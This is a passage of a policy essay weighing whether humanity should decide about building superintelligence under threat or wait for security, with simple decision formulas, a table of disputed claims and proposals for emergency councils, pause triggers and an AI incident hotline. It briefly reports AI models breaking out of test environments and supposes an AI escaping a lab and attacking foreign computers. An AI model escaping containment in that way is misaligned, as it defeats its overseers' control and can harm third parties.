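The best argument from decision quality for reaching existential security first begins with the fact that a decision to build superintelligence may be irreversible, so even a small loss of quality matters more. Danger may also bias everyone in the same direction. Fear of a rival gives a country a reason to want superintelligence, and that reason would disappear if the rivalry did. People in an epidemic might accept almost anything that promised a cure. Consulting more people doesn't remove a bias they all share. Frightened societies also tend to give a few leaders emergency powers, which can last for decades, so later generations could be less able to change a bad decision. People who were already safe could take another ten years to decide without losing much.

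Others can reply that danger seems to harm decisions less than poor organisation does. The comparisons of international crises mostly support this, and the effects of acute stress in the laboratory are small and brief. Britain's pandemic planning also showed that safety does not guarantee good thinking. On this view, a well-run council could do most of its work between emergencies and postpone what it can when one occurs.

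Waiting is arguably risky too. Reaching existential security requires hard decisions, for example about inspecting laboratories or reducing nuclear arsenals, and people would have to make them under the same threats that are supposed to impair their judgment. An agreement that allows only tool AI would have to survive changes of government and the loss of attention that tends to follow a scare. If it collapsed after 20 years, a few leaders might decide about superintelligence in a hurry, with no preparation.

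Amodei makes a related argument that stopping or pausing AI altogether is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Olle Häggström (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He pictures someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not make the driver safe, and he thinks Anthropic's 14 days are more like slowing to 85. The analogy is persuasive if stopping is possible and safe, but Amodei's objection is, in effect, that other developers would continue.

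A simple comparison shows how the three arguments fit together. Let q be the chance that people decide well under threat, Q the chance that they decide well in security, and s the chance that a wait succeeds, meaning that humanity reaches security with the choice still open. If a failed wait counts as a total loss, waiting gives the better chance of a good decision when:

s > q/Q

Suppose Q is 70%. If q is 60%, waiting is better only if its chance of success is more than 86%. If q is 35%, the chance has to be more than 50%. These thresholds are lower if people could still decide well after a failed wait.

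People who disagree about whether to wait are mostly disagreeing about four empirical claims:

| Claim | If true, it supports | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Years of threat make decisions much worse than years of safety | Waiting | Almost none, because crisis studies compare tense decisions with very tense ones |
| Crises force irreversible decisions that nobody can postpone | Waiting | Emergency laws and the events of September 2026, but no systematic count |
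| Good procedure removes most of the harm | Deliberating now | Support from experiments and crisis comparisons, though few tests had real stakes |
| People neglect a danger, or a temporary agreement about it, once they feel safe | Deliberating now | Britain's pandemic planning, which is one example |

The second claim is probably the easiest to test. Researchers could list every major decision that a group of governments made about a dangerous technology over a long period, then record how many came within a month of an emergency and how many were later reversed. They would also need to include emergencies that were not followed by any decision.

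The first claim matters most and is the hardest to settle. If the small effects found in the laboratory carried over to governments, q would be close to Q, and waiting would be worthwhile only if it were very reliable. But those experiments did not measure shared motives or emergency powers, which may do more harm than the effects of stress on memory, so the evidence can't rule out a large difference between q and Q. It does give people a reason to treat reversible and irreversible decisions differently. They can study superintelligence, test safeguards and negotiate inspections while dangers persist, since they can correct most mistakes in that work. The case for waiting is strongest for the step they could not undo.

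### Preparing a council for emergencies

A council that deliberates under threat can plan for interruptions, for example by having other people manage incidents. After its own models broke out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams. If a council's analysts also handled emergencies, each emergency would take them away from their long-term work in the same way, and they would return to it tired. The drawback of separation is that those who deliberate may not hear what the incident managers have learned. A written account of every incident, including what staff still don't understand, would reduce this problem. Heads of government would still have to deal with both, so separation would protect them less than their advisers.

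Fixing triggers in advance saves people from having to decide under pressure whether a situation is serious enough. OpenAI's rule does this by making a pause the default when staff can't tell whether an alarm is real. If a pause costs C, an undetected breach costs L, and the chance that the alarm is real is p, then pausing is worthwhile when:

p > C/L

If a breach would do 50 times as much harm as a pause, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real breach is above 2%. Most of their pauses will then turn out to be unnecessary, and managers who don't expect this may be tempted to weaken the rule. A fixed trigger suits only actions that are safe to take by mistake. An automatic rule to launch missiles on warning would have been disastrous in 1983 if Petrov had been unable to stop it.

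OpenAI has a rule for when to stop, but in September it had no equally precise public rule for when to start again. Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest during the decision to restart, when the rules are vaguest. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before training continues would help if someone outside the company judged them. The company has also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how AI development should slow or stop. Governments that agreed on such conditions during a calm period would have less to argue about in an emergency.

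Crisis measures should be temporary, but an expiry date affects some differently from others. If legislators are distracted and don't act, a crash programme to build superintelligence stops when its funding law expires, but dangerous work starts again when a pause expires. The expiry date then makes people safer in the first case and less safe in the second. A pause could instead have a fixed review date and continue until the developer has met the conditions for lifting it. In both cases, reviewers who had not voted for the measure would be less tempted to defend it, and requiring them to give reasons would make it harder to renew out of habit.

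A council could also forbid itself to take any irreversible step for a set period after an emergency. Ninety days would cover the physical effects of stress and give investigators time to correct the first reports. It would not outlast every political effect, since the public can rally behind a leader for much longer. The council would need an exception for cases in which delay would itself cause irreversible harm. Leaders would be tempted to use this exception whenever they felt threatened, so the council could require a separate body to approve each use.

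Rivals can reduce the time pressure of a race by telling each other more. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might stop Chinese leaders from treating it as a deliberate attack, provided they believed it. The people on both ends of the hotline would need authority, granted before the incident, to share embarrassing information within an hour.
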